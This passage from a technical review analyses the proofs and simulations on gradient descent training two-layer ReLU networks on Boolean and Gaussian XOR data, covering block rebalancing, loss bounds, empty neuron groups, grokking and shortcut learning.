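The discrepancy arises in Appendix C.2, which expresses g as an integral over the input's distance from the origin and its angle to the nearest arm of the decision boundary. The proof estimates the part of the integral from angles of at least 22.5 degrees. At those angles, D is of order 1/N only for inputs within a distance of order 1/N of the origin. These inputs have probability of order 1/N², so they contribute order 1/N³ to the integral. This is a valid lower bound because the smaller angles contribute a positive amount.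 However, the smaller angles include inputs close to an arm of the boundary at any distance from the origin. Those inputs have probability of order 1/N, so they contribute order 1/N² and dominate the total.

The mistake does not affect the main theorem, because Appendix C.4 uses only the lower bound, in an argument by contradiction. If N stayed below a certain multiple of log log d throughout later training, g would stay above a multiple of 1/(log log d)³. By the growth law, N would then exceed that multiple of log log d within a number of steps of order (log log d)⁴/η. Elsewhere, the theorem's proof compares error terms with g, which also requires only a lower bound on g.

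With g of order 1/N², N reaches the same level in only about (log log d)²/η steps. The proof's upper bound on the final loss is also loose. It is of order 1/√(log log d), whereas the ideal network's loss at that value of N is of order 1/log log d.

### Rebalancing with Boolean inputs

The growth law assumes that the blocks remain balanced. For Boolean inputs, Glasgow proves that training itself equalises them. The proof tracks four margins, one for each of the points ±μ1 and ±μ2 in the plane (scaled so that their coordinates are ±1). The margin at a point is the network's output there times the correct label, and it nearly equals the contribution of the block pointing in that direction.

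A heavy neuron in the μ1 block gets its signal only from inputs at μ1. Inputs at −μ1 do not activate it, and inputs at ±μ2 may activate it but are orthogonal to μ1, so they cannot push it in that direction. The block's growth rate is therefore proportional to the sample weight at μ1, which is large when the margin there is small. If one block has margin 1 and another has margin 3, their sample weights are 2/(1 + e) ≈ 0.54 and 2/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.095, so the weaker block grows almost six times as fast in percentage terms.

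Glasgow turns this into two inequalities that hold at every step, up to small errors. The smallest margin grows at least at the rate set by the largest of the four sample weights, and the largest margin grows at most at the rate set by the smallest weight. The blocks can enter later training unbalanced, with masses that differ by a power of log d, provided that each has a reasonable mass.

### How an oversized block can shrink

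With Gaussian inputs, a neuron in the μ1 block is active on the whole half-plane X1 > 0, and some of those inputs have label −1. Inputs with label +1 push the neuron towards μ1, and inputs with label −1 push it away. The inputs with label +1 are those with |X1| > |X2|, so they tend to have a larger X1. In a balanced network their push is therefore stronger, which makes g positive.

If the positive blocks become too heavy, the network misclassifies the inputs with label −1 near the boundary. Their sample weights rise towards 2, while the weights of inputs with label +1 fall towards 0. The balance of forces can then reverse, so that the signal components shrink. Glasgow saw this as the obstacle to extending the later part of the Boolean proof to Gaussian inputs.

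Suppose that each positive block has twice the mass of each negative one, so that the network misclassifies about 20% of inputs. For perfectly aligned neurons, we can calculate how fast the blocks then grow:

| Mass of each negative block | Mass of each positive block | Growth rate of the negative blocks | Growth rate of the positive blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +34% | +26% |
| 1 | 2 | +41% | −11% |
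| very large | twice as large | +41% | −30% |

The rates are per unit of training time, which is 100 steps at a step size of 0.01. While the output is small, both positive and negative blocks grow, with the negative ones growing slightly faster. Once the output is of order 1, the positive blocks shrink, as Glasgow worried they might.

A small imbalance is enough to cause the reversal. When the blocks are nearly equal, the force that enlarges all four blocks decreases as 1/N², but the force produced by an imbalance does not decrease with N. At N = 10, the positive blocks stop growing as soon as they are about 1.4% heavier than the negative ones.

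### How the proof carries balance forward

Braun and Imaizumi rely on the near-balance that early training leaves behind, and then limit how fast it can deteriorate. Appendix C.3 gives a recursion for the unbalance level,

U(t+1) ≤ (1 + 2ηζ^(1/4) g) U(t) + 5ηζ^(1/4) g,

and remarks that one can show it as in early training. Under this recursion U rises by at most about ζ^(1/4) times the elapsed training time, up to a constant, and so remains a power of 1/log d. The recursion contains no force that would bring U down.

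The step looks incomplete. The early argument relied on neurons not influencing one another, but in later training they do. The paper's bound on the effect of imbalance, 4|a|NU, allows the growth rates of two blocks to differ by an amount of order NU, with no factor of ζ^(1/4) to make this negligible. If these differences always favoured the heavier block, then over the (log log d)⁴ units of training time that the proof allows, they could multiply a tiny imbalance by more than any power of log d. The proof therefore has to use the direction of the interaction, which turns out to be favourable, as well as a bound on its size.

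### Why the loss pulls the blocks together

When the neurons are perfectly aligned, the output at any input is linear in the four block masses. The logistic loss is convex in the output, so the average loss is convex in the masses. A block's average margin is the rate at which the loss falls as the block's mass increases. By convexity, this margin decreases as the block's mass increases with the other masses fixed, and it can become negative when the block is oversized, as in the table.

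We can also compare the heaviest block with the lightest when all four masses differ. The force on the μ1 block depends only on its own mass and the masses of the μ2 and −μ2 blocks, because the −μ1 block is inactive wherever the μ1 block is active. Heavier negative blocks lower the output, which gives more weight to inputs with label +1 and less to inputs with label −1. Both changes increase the force on the μ1 block. The same holds for every block, with the signs exchanged for the negative ones.

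Let P be the mass of the heaviest block and Q the mass of the lightest. The blocks next to the heaviest block have mass at most P, so its average margin is no larger than in an ideal network with N = P. The blocks next to the lightest block have mass at least Q, so its average margin is no smaller than in an ideal network with N = Q. Since g falls as N grows, the heaviest block never grows by a larger percentage than the lightest, and the ratio P/Q never increases. This is the Gaussian counterpart of Glasgow's two inequalities. This argument assumes perfectly aligned neurons, very small steps and the exact gradient.

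The pull is zero at N = 0, so early training preserves whatever imbalance the random draw produced. For small N, the pull is proportional to N. For large N, a small difference between the positive and negative blocks decays at a rate of 2/√π ≈ 1.13 per unit of training time, and a small difference between two opposite blocks, such as μ1 and −μ1, decays at half that rate.

Most of the correction happens early. By the time N reaches 1, a small difference between the positive and negative blocks has shrunk to about 4% of its original size, and a difference between opposite blocks to about 15%. In a network of 400 neurons, whose blocks leave early training with a typical error of 13%, these differences would then be roughly 0.5% and 2%, leaving very little of the misclassification that the random draw would have caused.

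The same calculation estimates how much a neuron's signal component shrinks when its growth reverses. If the positive blocks again start twice as heavy as the negative ones, and N is large, where the reversal is strongest, the positive blocks lose about 27% of their mass before the negative ones catch up and the reversal ends. For a neuron with |a| = s, the signal component shrinks by about 15%. A heavy neuron's signal component is many times longer than its other parts, so the neuron stays heavy.

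A complete proof would have to combine this pull with the errors from noise components and finite batches. The pull keeps these errors from accumulating throughout later training. When N is large, an error that keeps driving the positive and negative blocks apart at a rate e leaves an imbalance of only about e/1.13.

#### What the unbalance level would show

The pull acts on each block's total contribution to the output, whereas Braun and Imaizumi define U through averages within blocks. In a network of finite width, training should therefore equalise the totals but leave the averages unequal, with each block's average inversely proportional to its number of neurons. With 400 neurons, the four averages would keep a spread of about 9%, the typical random variation in block size, even if the totals were equal. Braun and Imaizumi report that the block masses in their simulation stay approximately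 balanced, which is compatible with a spread of this size. A plot of the four totals would test the rebalancing more directly, since they should move closer together as N approaches 1.

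## What has been proved and what simulations show

The pull that equalises the blocks was calculated for perfectly aligned neurons. The two main theorems concern the network that minibatch gradient descent actually trains. In both, if d is large enough and the training settings lie in certain ranges, then with high probability the average loss on new inputs is small at some step of training. Neither guarantees that the loss stays small afterwards.

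### Two theorems with almost the same conditions

Glasgow proved the theorem for Boolean XOR. Braun and Imaizumi presented the theorem for Gaussian XOR at AISTATS, a statistics and machine learning conference, in May 2026. In the table, C is a large unspecified constant and logarithms are natural.

| | Boolean XOR | Gaussian XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Initial length θ of each w | (log d)^(−C) | (log d)^(−C) |
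| Number of neurons | between 1/θ and d^C | polynomial in d |
| Batch size | at least d/θ | at least d/θ |
| Step size η | between d^(−C) and θ | of order θ |
| Number of steps | at most C(log d)/η | of order (log d)^(C+1) |
| Loss reached | a negative power of log d | of order 1/√(log log d) |

With the smallest batch and a step size of θ, training in both theorems takes about (log d)/θ steps of d/θ samples each, which is d·(log d)^(2C+1) samples up to a constant. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is about d samples, while a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d². But the logarithmic factors can be large: for d = 600 and θ = 0.01, the total is 38 million samples, about a hundred times d².

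The conditions differ mainly in width. The Boolean proof works with as few as 1/θ neurons because later training evens out the groups, whereas the Gaussian proof needs more than d neurons to make the blocks nearly equal beforehand.

Both statements are somewhat stronger than their proofs support. Glasgow's formal lemma for early training requires batches of d/θ² and holds with probability 1 − θ, whereas the theorem states a batch size of d/θ and a failure probability smaller than any power of 1/d. The larger batch adds only logarithmic factors. The Gaussian theorem has a more serious problem because, as already described, its argument for balance in later training looks incomplete.

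### The Gaussian loss bound at real sizes

The theorem bounds the loss by an unspecified constant times 1/√(log log d). Without the constant, the bound is 0.73 at d = 600 and 0.62 at d = one million. It falls to 0.1 only when log log d = 100, which requires a d with about 10^43 digits. An untrained network, like one that always outputs zero, has a loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. If the constant exceeds about 2.2, the bound at d = one million is higher than this loss.

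The proof shows where the number comes from. Braun and Imaizumi stop training when N, the contribution of each block to the output, reaches order log log d. They then split the inputs at a distance of ε = 1/√(log log d) from the decision boundary. Inputs farther away than ε have a small loss because the output there is large. Closer inputs may have a loss as high as that of a zero output, and the proof relies on there being few of them. At realistic sizes there are many:

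| d | ε | Inputs within ε of the boundary | Their contribution at a loss of 1.39 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.73 | 79% | 1.09 |
| one million | 0.62 | 71% | 0.99 |
| 10^100 | 0.43 | 55% | 0.77 |

So the theorem is about the limit of large d, and it gives no useful number for any network that anyone will train. The same is true of the Boolean theorem. Glasgow's proof bounds the loss by about 4ζ^(1/200), where the tolerance ζ is a power of 1/log d. This bound is below 1.39 only if ζ is smaller than about 10^(−92). The constants were presumably chosen for convenience, and a more careful proof could improve them a great deal.

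### How much of the slow rate comes from the zero margin

Braun and Imaizumi are partly right to attribute the slower rate to the missing margin, which makes the problem intrinsically harder. The two proofs stop at networks of similar size, since Glasgow's also ends when the output at the four points is of order log log d. At that size, the Boolean loss is a power of 1/log d because it falls exponentially with the output, whereas the ideal network's loss of about 1.86/N is only of order 1/log log d.

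The remaining square root is an artifact of the proof, which sets ε to about 1/√N. With ε = (log N)/N, the same split would give a bound of order (log N)/N, nearly as good as the exact 1.86/N.

Stopping so early weakens the theorem more. Training longer would gain little in Boolean XOR, because the blocks grow so slowly, but in Gaussian XOR the ideal network's loss keeps falling like 1.36/√t, where t is the training time. The theorem's step count already allows a training time of order log d, but the later stage of the proof uses only (log log d)⁴ of it. If that stage ran for a time of log d instead, the ideal network's loss would be about 1.36/√(log d), and the number of samples would still be d times a power of log d.

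The real network would have to stay close to the ideal one for that long, with its noise components and the imbalance between blocks remaining small compared with the average margin, which would be of order 1/log d by then. The proof can set the noise tolerance to a much higher power of 1/log d. Controlling the imbalance is harder and would probably require the rebalancing pull. If it can be done, the only effect of the zero margin is the slower 1/√t decay, and the doubly logarithmic rate is an artefact of the proof.

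### Correct classification away from the boundary

The loss depends on the network's confidence as well as its correctness, but a corollary deals with correctness alone. Braun and Imaizumi consider a given input whose first two coordinates both exceed ε in absolute value, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1. Under the conditions of the theorem, the trained network classifies this input correctly with probability at least 1 − exp(−C(log d)^c), where c and C are constants greater than 1. As d grows, the chance of an error falls faster than any power of 1/d. The corollary covers 85% of inputs for ε = 0.1 and 38% for ε = 0.5.

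The proof compares three quantities. As before, z is the part of the input in the plane of the first two coordinates.

- The ideal network's output at z has the correct sign and a size of at least √2·Nε.
- Unequal blocks change the output by at most NU‖z‖, where U is the unbalance level.
- The irrelevant coordinates change it by a random amount. If they move by some distance, the output moves by at most ζN times that distance, so a standard inequality for Gaussian variables makes a change as large as √2·Nε extremely unlikely.

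All three are proportional to N, so N cancels when we compare them, and accuracy does not depend on the slow growth of N. The network classifies these inputs correctly once its weight is concentrated in heavy neurons and its blocks are nearly equal, even if its output is still small. The same argument works if ε shrinks slowly with d, as long as ε stays well above ζ and U. This suggests that the share of misclassified inputs falls like a power of 1/log d, much faster than the bound on the loss does.

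The corollary as stated fails for inputs extremely far from the origin, where U‖z‖ is larger than ε. A slight imbalance rotates the arms of the decision boundary, and a rotated arm eventually leaves any strip of fixed width around the true boundary. Inputs that far out are so rare under a Gaussian distribution that this makes no practical difference.

The ideal network classifies every input correctly, even close to the boundary, where Braun and Imaizumi also describe misclassification as unavoidable. Its output is unavoidably small there, which raises the loss without reducing accuracy. Errors near the boundary come from imbalance and leftover noise components.

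### The main simulation

Braun and Imaizumi trained a network with d = 600, m = 400 neurons, M = 82,000 and θ = η = 0.01. They don't say what the number M stands for, but it is most likely the batch size. Their description of the training method uses M with a subscript t for the set of V samples in the batch at step t, and 82,000 meets the theorem's requirement of at least d/θ = 60,000 samples per batch. The supplementary material makes this less certain by counting training in "epochs", which normally means passes over a fixed dataset.

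If each of the 30,000 steps used 82,000 new samples, the run used about 2.5 billion samples, nearly 7,000 times d². In that case, the run tests how the neurons move, but not whether a network learns from fewer samples than a kernel method. If the 82,000 samples were a fixed training set, the network would have learned from less than a quarter of d² samples, which would be a much stronger result, but the paper does not claim this.

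The paper plots the weights in the plane of the first two coordinates after 8,000, 12,000 and 30,000 steps. The neurons gather along the four signal directions and the learned decision boundary becomes sharper, with errors only very close to the true boundary. Another plot shows that the four block masses grow at similar rates while the residual mass, the sum over all neurons of |a| times the length of the noise component, stays small. The residual is a sum over 400 neurons, while a block mass is an average over about 100. If the plot follows these definitions, the comparison inflates the residual relative to the block masses, so its small size is good evidence that the network is signal-heavy.

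With the paper's stated initialisation, loss and update rule, the growth law of the previous section roughly predicts that N reaches 1 after about 4,700 steps. N should then be about 6, 10 and 20 at the three snapshots, with a loss of about 0.09 at the last. All three snapshots would therefore fall in later training, when the output is no longer small. Comparing these values with the plotted masses, whose averages should be about 4N, would directly test the growth law, but the paper does not make this quantitative comparison.

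To keep their weight plots readable, Braun and Imaizumi leave out many neurons and show only those that started with a strong signal. Their stated threshold for the initial signal component is 2θ(log d)/√d, but the one they used must have been lower. At d = 600 the stated threshold is 12.8 times the typical size θ/√d, and the chance that even one of 400 random neurons passes it is negligible. Because of this selection, the plots are weak evidence about the neurons that started with almost no signal.

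### Variations on the task

The supplementary experiments use a smaller network, with d = 120, m = 100, η = 0.05, θ = 0.01 and M = 6,400, trained for up to a million epochs. If M is again the batch size, it is about half the d/θ = 12,000 that the theorem requires. The width m is also below d, as in the main simulation. These runs therefore test whether the behaviour extends beyond the proved conditions.

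#### Other input distributions

Training succeeds when the inputs are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d. This is a fair test of the zero-margin setting, since 19% of uniform inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 15% of Gaussian ones. Training also succeeds on XOR cluster data modelled on the four clouds of Xu and colleagues, which the paper calls Gaussian XOR. The paper does not state how far apart the clouds are, so it is unclear how much they overlap. Braun and Imaizumi report that training succeeds only if the distribution is symmetric with respect to the four signal directions.

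#### Wrong labels

Flipping 5% of the labels at random clearly worsens the test loss. The learned boundary is only slightly biased, but the weights no longer grow neatly along the signal directions. Braun and Imaizumi interpret this as a sign that gradient descent is vulnerable to mislabelled data.

A calculation with the ideal network suggests that flipped labels would make the test loss far worse even with a perfect decision boundary, because the logistic loss discourages confidence when some labels are wrong. A flipped sample far from the boundary counts as a confident mistake, so it has almost the maximum weight in the gradient and pushes the blocks to shrink. With 5% of labels flipped, this push cancels the growth of the blocks at N ≈ 4.4, where the loss on correctly labelled inputs is about 0.36. Without flipped labels, N would reach about 300 after a million steps and the loss would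 be about 0.006.

Flipped labels can also explain the disordered weights. A neuron may point almost along μ1 but have a small component along μ2. Near the line μ1·x = 0, correctly labelled inputs shrink this component and inputs with flipped labels enlarge it. As the output grows, the correctly labelled inputs contribute less to the gradient and the flipped ones contribute more. Once N is above roughly 2.5, the flipped inputs have the larger effect and the neuron drifts away from its signal direction.

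Neither effect requires the network to memorise individual samples. Memorisation would be a third possibility if the 6,400 samples were a fixed training set, because the network has about 12,000 weights. The paper's remark that training is sensitive to "overtraining" would fit memorisation, but the method it describes uses a new batch at every step.

#### Unequal variances

In the anisotropic experiment, with variance 5 along μ1 and 1 along μ2, the network still recovers the decision boundary, but the neurons' directions become disordered. The printed covariance matrix contains only these two terms, which, read literally, sets the other 118 noise coordinates to zero and leaves a two-dimensional problem. Those coordinates more likely kept a variance of 1, but the text does not specify this.

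#### A sinusoidal boundary

The last variant replaces XOR with the rule sgn(x2 − sin x1). The network learns a nearly straight boundary, with its weights in the plane of x1 and x2, and training stops improving after about 5,000 epochs. The architecture is enough to explain this, though Braun and Imaizumi list it among the limits of the training dynamics. The neurons have no offsets, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the weights lie in the plane, the decision boundary must therefore consist of straight rays from the origin and cannot follow a sine curve. The best boundary of this kind is a line with a slope of about 0.87, which misclassifies about 3% of inputs, so successful training would produce a nearly straight boundary. Adding offsets to the neurons would show whether gradient descent can learn the curve.

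#### Runs and sizes

The paper does not report the number of random seeds for any experiment. It tests two widths, 400 and 100, each at a single dimension d, so the results cannot show how the imbalance between blocks depends on width or how the loss depends on d. The results support the qualitative picture of four groups that grow together, but they do not test the rates in the theorem, and no experiment of feasible size could test a rate in log log d.

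### Other work from 2026

LaBonte and Muthukumar (June 2026) keep Glasgow's network, random start, logistic loss and fresh batches. They add a shortcut, a feature that is easier to learn than XOR but only spuriously related to the label, and prove that gradient descent learns it first.

*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (October 2026) studies a two-layer network trained with the logistic loss and a constant or increasing step size. It covers steps at and beyond the edge of stability, where steps are so large that the loss may not fall every time. Glasgow, and Braun and Imaizumi, assume much smaller steps. The paper cites Glasgow's theorem alongside two other results on XOR. Frei and colleagues (2023) proved that a ReLU network with fixed output weights can learn XOR data from noisy labels, which makes their result the most relevant to the experiment with flipped labels.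 Taheri and colleagues (2025) proved that large steps work for quadratic activations and a linear loss.

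## Missing, uneven and misdirected groups

The pull towards equal blocks works only on blocks that contain neurons. Each block grows by a percentage of its current mass, so an empty block stays empty. Braun and Imaizumi's networks are too wide for this to matter, since the chance of an empty block is about one in a trillion with 100 neurons and about 4 in 10^50 with 400. Empty blocks are common in networks of ten neurons.

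### Empty blocks in narrow networks

The random start puts each neuron in one of the four blocks with probability 1/4, independently of the others. With m neurons, a given block is empty with probability (3/4)^m, and a given pair of blocks with probability (1/2)^m. Adding the probabilities for the four single blocks counts a start with two empty blocks twice, so we subtract the six pairs and then add back the four cases with three empty blocks:

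P(at least one empty block) = 4(3/4)^m − 6(1/2)^m + 4(1/4)^m.

For m = 4 this is (324 − 96 + 4)/256 = 29/32, or 91%.

| Neurons | All four blocks present | Exactly one missing | Two or more missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% | 56% | 34% |
| 8 | 62% | 35% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 78% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |

Beyond this range, each additional neuron cuts the remaining risk by about a quarter. The risk falls below 1% at 21 neurons and below one in a million at 53.

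Suppose the −μ1 block is empty and the other neurons are perfectly aligned. Wherever μ1·x is negative, the output is then a negative multiple of |μ2·x|, so the network misclassifies every input closest to −μ1, where the correct label is +1. Those inputs are 25% of the total. The loss on each of them is at least 1.39, which keeps the average loss at least about 0.35 however long training lasts. If both blocks of one class are missing, the network predicts the other class everywhere and is wrong half the time.

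The remaining neurons cannot repair the gap. The neurons along μ1 have the right output sign, but they are inactive on the misclassified inputs and so get no gradient from them. The neurons along ±μ2 are active on some of these inputs, which push them away and turn them slightly towards μ1. This can raise the output in the gap to zero but no further.

A different random start would prevent the problem. Each random vector w would be used for four neurons, with weight vectors w, −w, w and −w and output weights θ, θ, −θ and −θ. For any w, the two neurons with positive output weights then fall into the μ1 and −μ1 blocks, and the two with negative output weights fall into the μ2 and −μ2 blocks. The quarter-turn start described earlier also equalises all four masses, but it requires knowing which plane contains the signal. This start doesn't require that knowledge, but it leaves the μ1 and μ2 blocks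 unequal.

### Bad classifiers on four clouds

For XOR cluster data, *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* derives the same probabilities from the training dynamics. The four centres, ±μ and ±ν, have length 1, and the clouds have the same small variance in every coordinate. A ReLU network trains on one new sample per step, with a step size of order one over the input dimension and a penalty of α/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The analysis lets the dimension go to infinity, then shrinks the clouds.

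If α is below 1/8, training settles in a state where each neuron is either zero or points along one of the four centres. In every group that has neurons, the squared output weights add up to log((1 − 4α)/(4α)), which is about 0.41 at α = 0.1. This total is the same however many neurons the group contains, as the pull on block totals would suggest.

With four neurons, a random start leads to the optimal classifier with probability 3/32 and to a worse one with probability 29/32. For other widths, the paper calculates the probability of reaching the optimal classifier by summing over the number of positive neurons. This equals the probability that no block is empty. In 500 four-neuron runs of 50,000 steps each in 500 dimensions, the fractions matched the predicted probabilities. The failure rate does not shrink as the dimension grows, so only more neurons or a different start would help.

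The bad outcomes are unstable in principle, but the network can stay near them for a very long time. If two neurons share the μ group and the −μ group is empty, any split of their total size is an equilibrium. To escape, one of them would have to shrink to zero and regrow in another direction. Sampling noise can shift the split, but its effect on a neuron is proportional to the neuron's size, so it fades as the neuron approaches zero.

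The same failure occurs in a problem that a linear classifier can solve. When the data form two clouds, one per class, a two-neuron network needs one positive and one negative neuron. Half of all random initializations lack one of the two, and those runs settle on a classifier that misclassifies half of the data.

A year earlier, Refinetti and colleagues had run 20 simulations at each width, in 800 dimensions with noise variance 0.1 and centres of length 1. Wider networks found the optimal solution more often, but those that found it were no more accurate than the narrow ones that did. At this noise level, even a classifier that knows the centres misclassifies about 2.5% of points. By the formula above, about 2 of the 20 runs would succeed with four neurons and about 16 with ten. The formula may not hold exactly here, because they trained with squared error.

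The squared error also affects the final directions. In a run with eight neurons, the weight vectors first pointed at the four centres and later turned slightly away from them, because pointing exactly at the centres gives nearly optimal accuracy but does not minimise the squared error. This change barely affects accuracy.

These analyses assume Gaussian noise around the centres. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) extends the limiting dynamics to other noise distributions and gives XOR-type clouds as an example. The risk of a missing group is therefore probably not limited to Gaussian clouds.

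### Counting groups from the curvature of the loss

A missing group is also visible in the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

For the logistic loss, the Hessian with respect to the output weights is the average over inputs of p(1 − p) r rᵀ, where p is the predicted probability of one class and r is the vector of neuron responses σ(w·x). When the clouds are tight, r takes only four values, one per centre. After training, each neuron responds only to its own centre, so the four response vectors do not overlap and each contributes one eigenvector with a large eigenvalue. If a group is empty, no neuron responds to its centre and that eigenvector is missing. The number of large eigenvalues therefore equals the number of non-empty groups.

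Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) proved this kind of alignment for both layers in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*. After a number of steps proportional to the dimension, each neuron's weight vector lies almost entirely in the plane of the two centre directions, which the top two eigenvectors of that neuron's part of the Hessian also span. The output weights lie close to the span of the top four eigenvectors of their part of the Hessian.

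Ben Arous and colleagues illustrated the result with 20 neurons in 1,000 dimensions and noise variance 0.1. At the start, the output-weight part had a single large eigenvalue, because ReLU responses are never negative. Four eigenvalues separated from the rest during training, but runs from bad starts ended with only one, two or three, matching the number of clouds the network could classify. They suggest using this count as a stopping rule, since anyone who knows the task has four clouds can tell when a run has missed one.

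According to *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025), the result requires the noise variance to be a sufficiently small constant and the ratio of samples to dimension to be a sufficiently large one. Gaussian XOR has no gap between classes and falls outside this range. The count should still work there for a network of perfectly aligned neurons, because every response vector is then a combination of at most four fixed vectors, one for each non-empty block. But neighbouring blocks respond to the same inputs, so an eigenvector would no longer correspond to a single block.

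### Memorising first and generalising later

Xu and colleagues apply gradient descent to the same n samples from four clouds at every step, instead of using new samples each time as in the settings so far. A small constant fraction of the labels are flipped. They train only the weight vectors and fix each output weight at 1/√m or −1/√m. The dimension d exceeds a large multiple of n² times the squared length of the centres, so any two training inputs are almost perpendicular.

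#### After one step

The initial weights are so small that the first step replaces them almost completely. Each neuron's weight vector becomes roughly proportional to a·Σ y x, summed over the samples that activated it. Every sample activates about half of the neurons. Adding up the positive and negative neurons cancels the nonlinearity, because σ(u) − σ(−u) = u, so the output is approximately proportional to x·Σ y_i x_i, summed over all n samples.

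This is a linear classifier. On a training input x_k, the term y_k‖x_k‖² is about y_k·d and outweighs all the other terms, so the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones. On a new input it does no better than guessing, because each class consists of two opposite clouds. The neurons have not yet formed groups, because the components of the positive neurons along μ1 and along μ2 have nearly the same distribution.

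#### After more steps

Groups form because small imbalances in the first activations persist. Suppose the μ1 cloud activates a positive neuron slightly more than the −μ1 cloud does. Samples labelled +1 that activate the neuron pull it towards themselves and keep activating it. As its component along μ1 grows, the neuron becomes active on the rest of the μ1 cloud, so about n/4 samples pull it towards μ1. Only the roughly n/8 samples from the −μ1 cloud that activated it at the start pull the other way. The net pull is nearly constant, so the component along μ1 grows in proportion to the number of steps.

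The samples from ±μ2 mostly carry the label −1, so they push a positive neuron away when they activate it, and the pushes from the two opposite clouds nearly cancel. Xu and colleagues prove that a neuron's component along the wrong pair of centres grows more slowly than its component along the right pair, by a factor of order √((log n)/n). The positive neurons end up along ±μ1 and the negative ones along ±μ2.

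Between roughly n^0.01 and √n steps, the network still fits every training label, and its error on new inputs with correct labels is at most exp(−c·n^2.01) for some constant c. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The proof stops at √n steps because it requires all samples to keep nearly equal weight in the gradient, which prevents flipped labels from gaining too much influence.

#### How these groups differ

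The neurons form four groups, but their weights contain much more memorised noise than signal. Counting the samples that pull on a neuron in the μ1 group shows that its memorised noise is longer than its signal component by a factor of at least order √n. The network still generalises because a new input is almost perpendicular to the memorised noise, and the input's cluster centre is long enough for the signal component to decide the output.

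The groups may also be quite uneven. The proof guarantees only that each one starts with a share of the neurons that shrinks slowly as n grows. This guarantee is enough for well-separated clouds but would not be for Gaussian XOR.

Whether the network memorises in a single step depends on the distance between the clouds as well as on the dimension. In Frei and colleagues' result on noisy XOR data, the cloud centres are farther from the origin and the training error stays close to the share of flipped labels, so the network does not memorise those labels.

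In Gaussian XOR, a network can't go from memorising to generalising in this way. The inputs are nearly perpendicular in the proof's sense only if d is well above n², but learning takes a number of samples roughly proportional to d. A network that reuses a training set of order d samples could still memorise in other ways, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Braun and Imaizumi analyse that case.

### A shortcut that attracts the neurons

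LaBonte and Muthukumar add a third coordinate, x3, to Boolean XOR as a shortcut. It agrees with the label on a fraction 1 − λ of the inputs, where λ < 1/2, so a network that outputs x3 is right on this majority and wrong on the minority.

#### Why the shortcut comes first

The label correlates directly with x3, but with x1 and x2 only through their product. At the start, the force on a neuron along x3 is therefore about |a|(1/2 − λ), whatever the neuron's direction. The force along its XOR signal direction is proportional to the signal component it already has, and is about 0.4|a|/√d for a typical neuron. With d = 100 and λ = 0.1, the force is about 0.4|a| along x3 and 0.04|a| along the signal direction.

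About half of the neurons start with an x3 component whose sign does not match the sign of their output weight. The force corrects this within about √((log d)/d)/η steps. The x3 component then grows exponentially and dominates the neuron after about another (log log d)/η steps. Neurons with positive output weights point along +x3 and those with negative output weights along −x3, so the network has two groups instead of four, and the two groups together compute a multiple of x3.

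The XOR component also grows exponentially, but it starts much smaller, and the shortcut then suppresses it in two ways. First, the network classifies the majority samples confidently, so they contribute little to the gradient. Second, x3 now determines whether a neuron is active, so inputs at μ1 and −μ1 activate it equally often and their gradient contributions along the signal direction cancel.

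LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut still dominates after (log d)/η steps, up to a log log d factor. The network would need about that many steps to learn XOR without x3. With high probability, accuracy after these steps is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for a large constant C. The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d. If the initial weights are as small as a power of 1/d, the theorem holds even though the network sees many more samples than XOR alone would require.

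#### When the XOR directions return

With a constant λ, the minority samples eventually stop the shortcut from growing. As the x3 component grows, misclassified samples gain weight until x3 and the label are uncorrelated in the weighted data. At that point only the XOR signal can reduce the loss further.

In simulations with ten neurons and d = 100, the x3 component rises, overshoots and falls back when λ is large enough. Around step 500, several neurons with small x3 components pick up the XOR signal, while the neurons with large x3 components have little of it, so the network splits into two separate parts. The XOR part is larger when λ is larger, but the network never fully unlearns the shortcut. In runs with 50 neurons and large λ, the network eventually classifies both the majority and the minority perfectly.

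Qiu, Kuang and Goel had found the same separation in *Complexity Matters* (2024), where the label and the shortcut are both products of ±1 coordinates and the shortcut uses fewer coordinates. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the separation explains why retraining only the output layer can make a network rely less on a shortcut, since it can give more weight to the part that learned the signal.

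They also use an idealised model of one neuron to estimate when the XOR component overtakes the x3 component. In this model, the x3 component settles at √γ, where γ = log((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR component then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ per unit of training time. With the settings of the ten-neuron simulation, the XOR component would overtake after roughly 700 steps for λ = 0.25, 1,900 for λ = 0.01 and 11,600 for λ = 0.001. The estimate for λ = 0.25 is of the same order as the simulated time.

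The model is only a rough guide because it treats an upper bound on the signal's growth as exact and puts both features in the same neuron, whereas the simulated networks keep them in different neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full analysis for constant λ open, and their theorem does not cover Gaussian inputs.

#### The balance of the four XOR groups

The shortcut should not favour any of the four signal directions. The earlier quarter-turn argument still applies if the turn also reverses the sign of x3, which preserves the agreement between x3 and the label. In an infinitely wide network, the four XOR blocks therefore have equal mass at all times, even if the shortcut keeps them small.

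In a narrow network, the shortcut occupies some of the neurons, which makes it more likely that an XOR direction has no neuron. If five of ten neurons follow x3 and the other five are spread at random over the four XOR directions, every direction gets a neuron in only 23% of runs. The shortcut also hides much of the effect of a missing direction, because the network can still use x3 on inputs there. It then misclassifies mainly the minority inputs at that direction, which make up λ/4 of all inputs.

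## Mean-field descriptions of the neuron population

Missing blocks and random imbalance both come from drawing a finite number of neurons, so neither occurs in an infinitely wide network. Since around 2018, researchers have studied this limit by replacing the m neurons with a probability distribution ρ over pairs (w, a) and tracking how ρ changes during training.

### The equation for the distribution

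The network averages over its neurons, so the distribution is all that we need to compute the output:

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) dρ(w, a).

With very small steps and the exact gradient, a neuron at (w, a) moves with velocity

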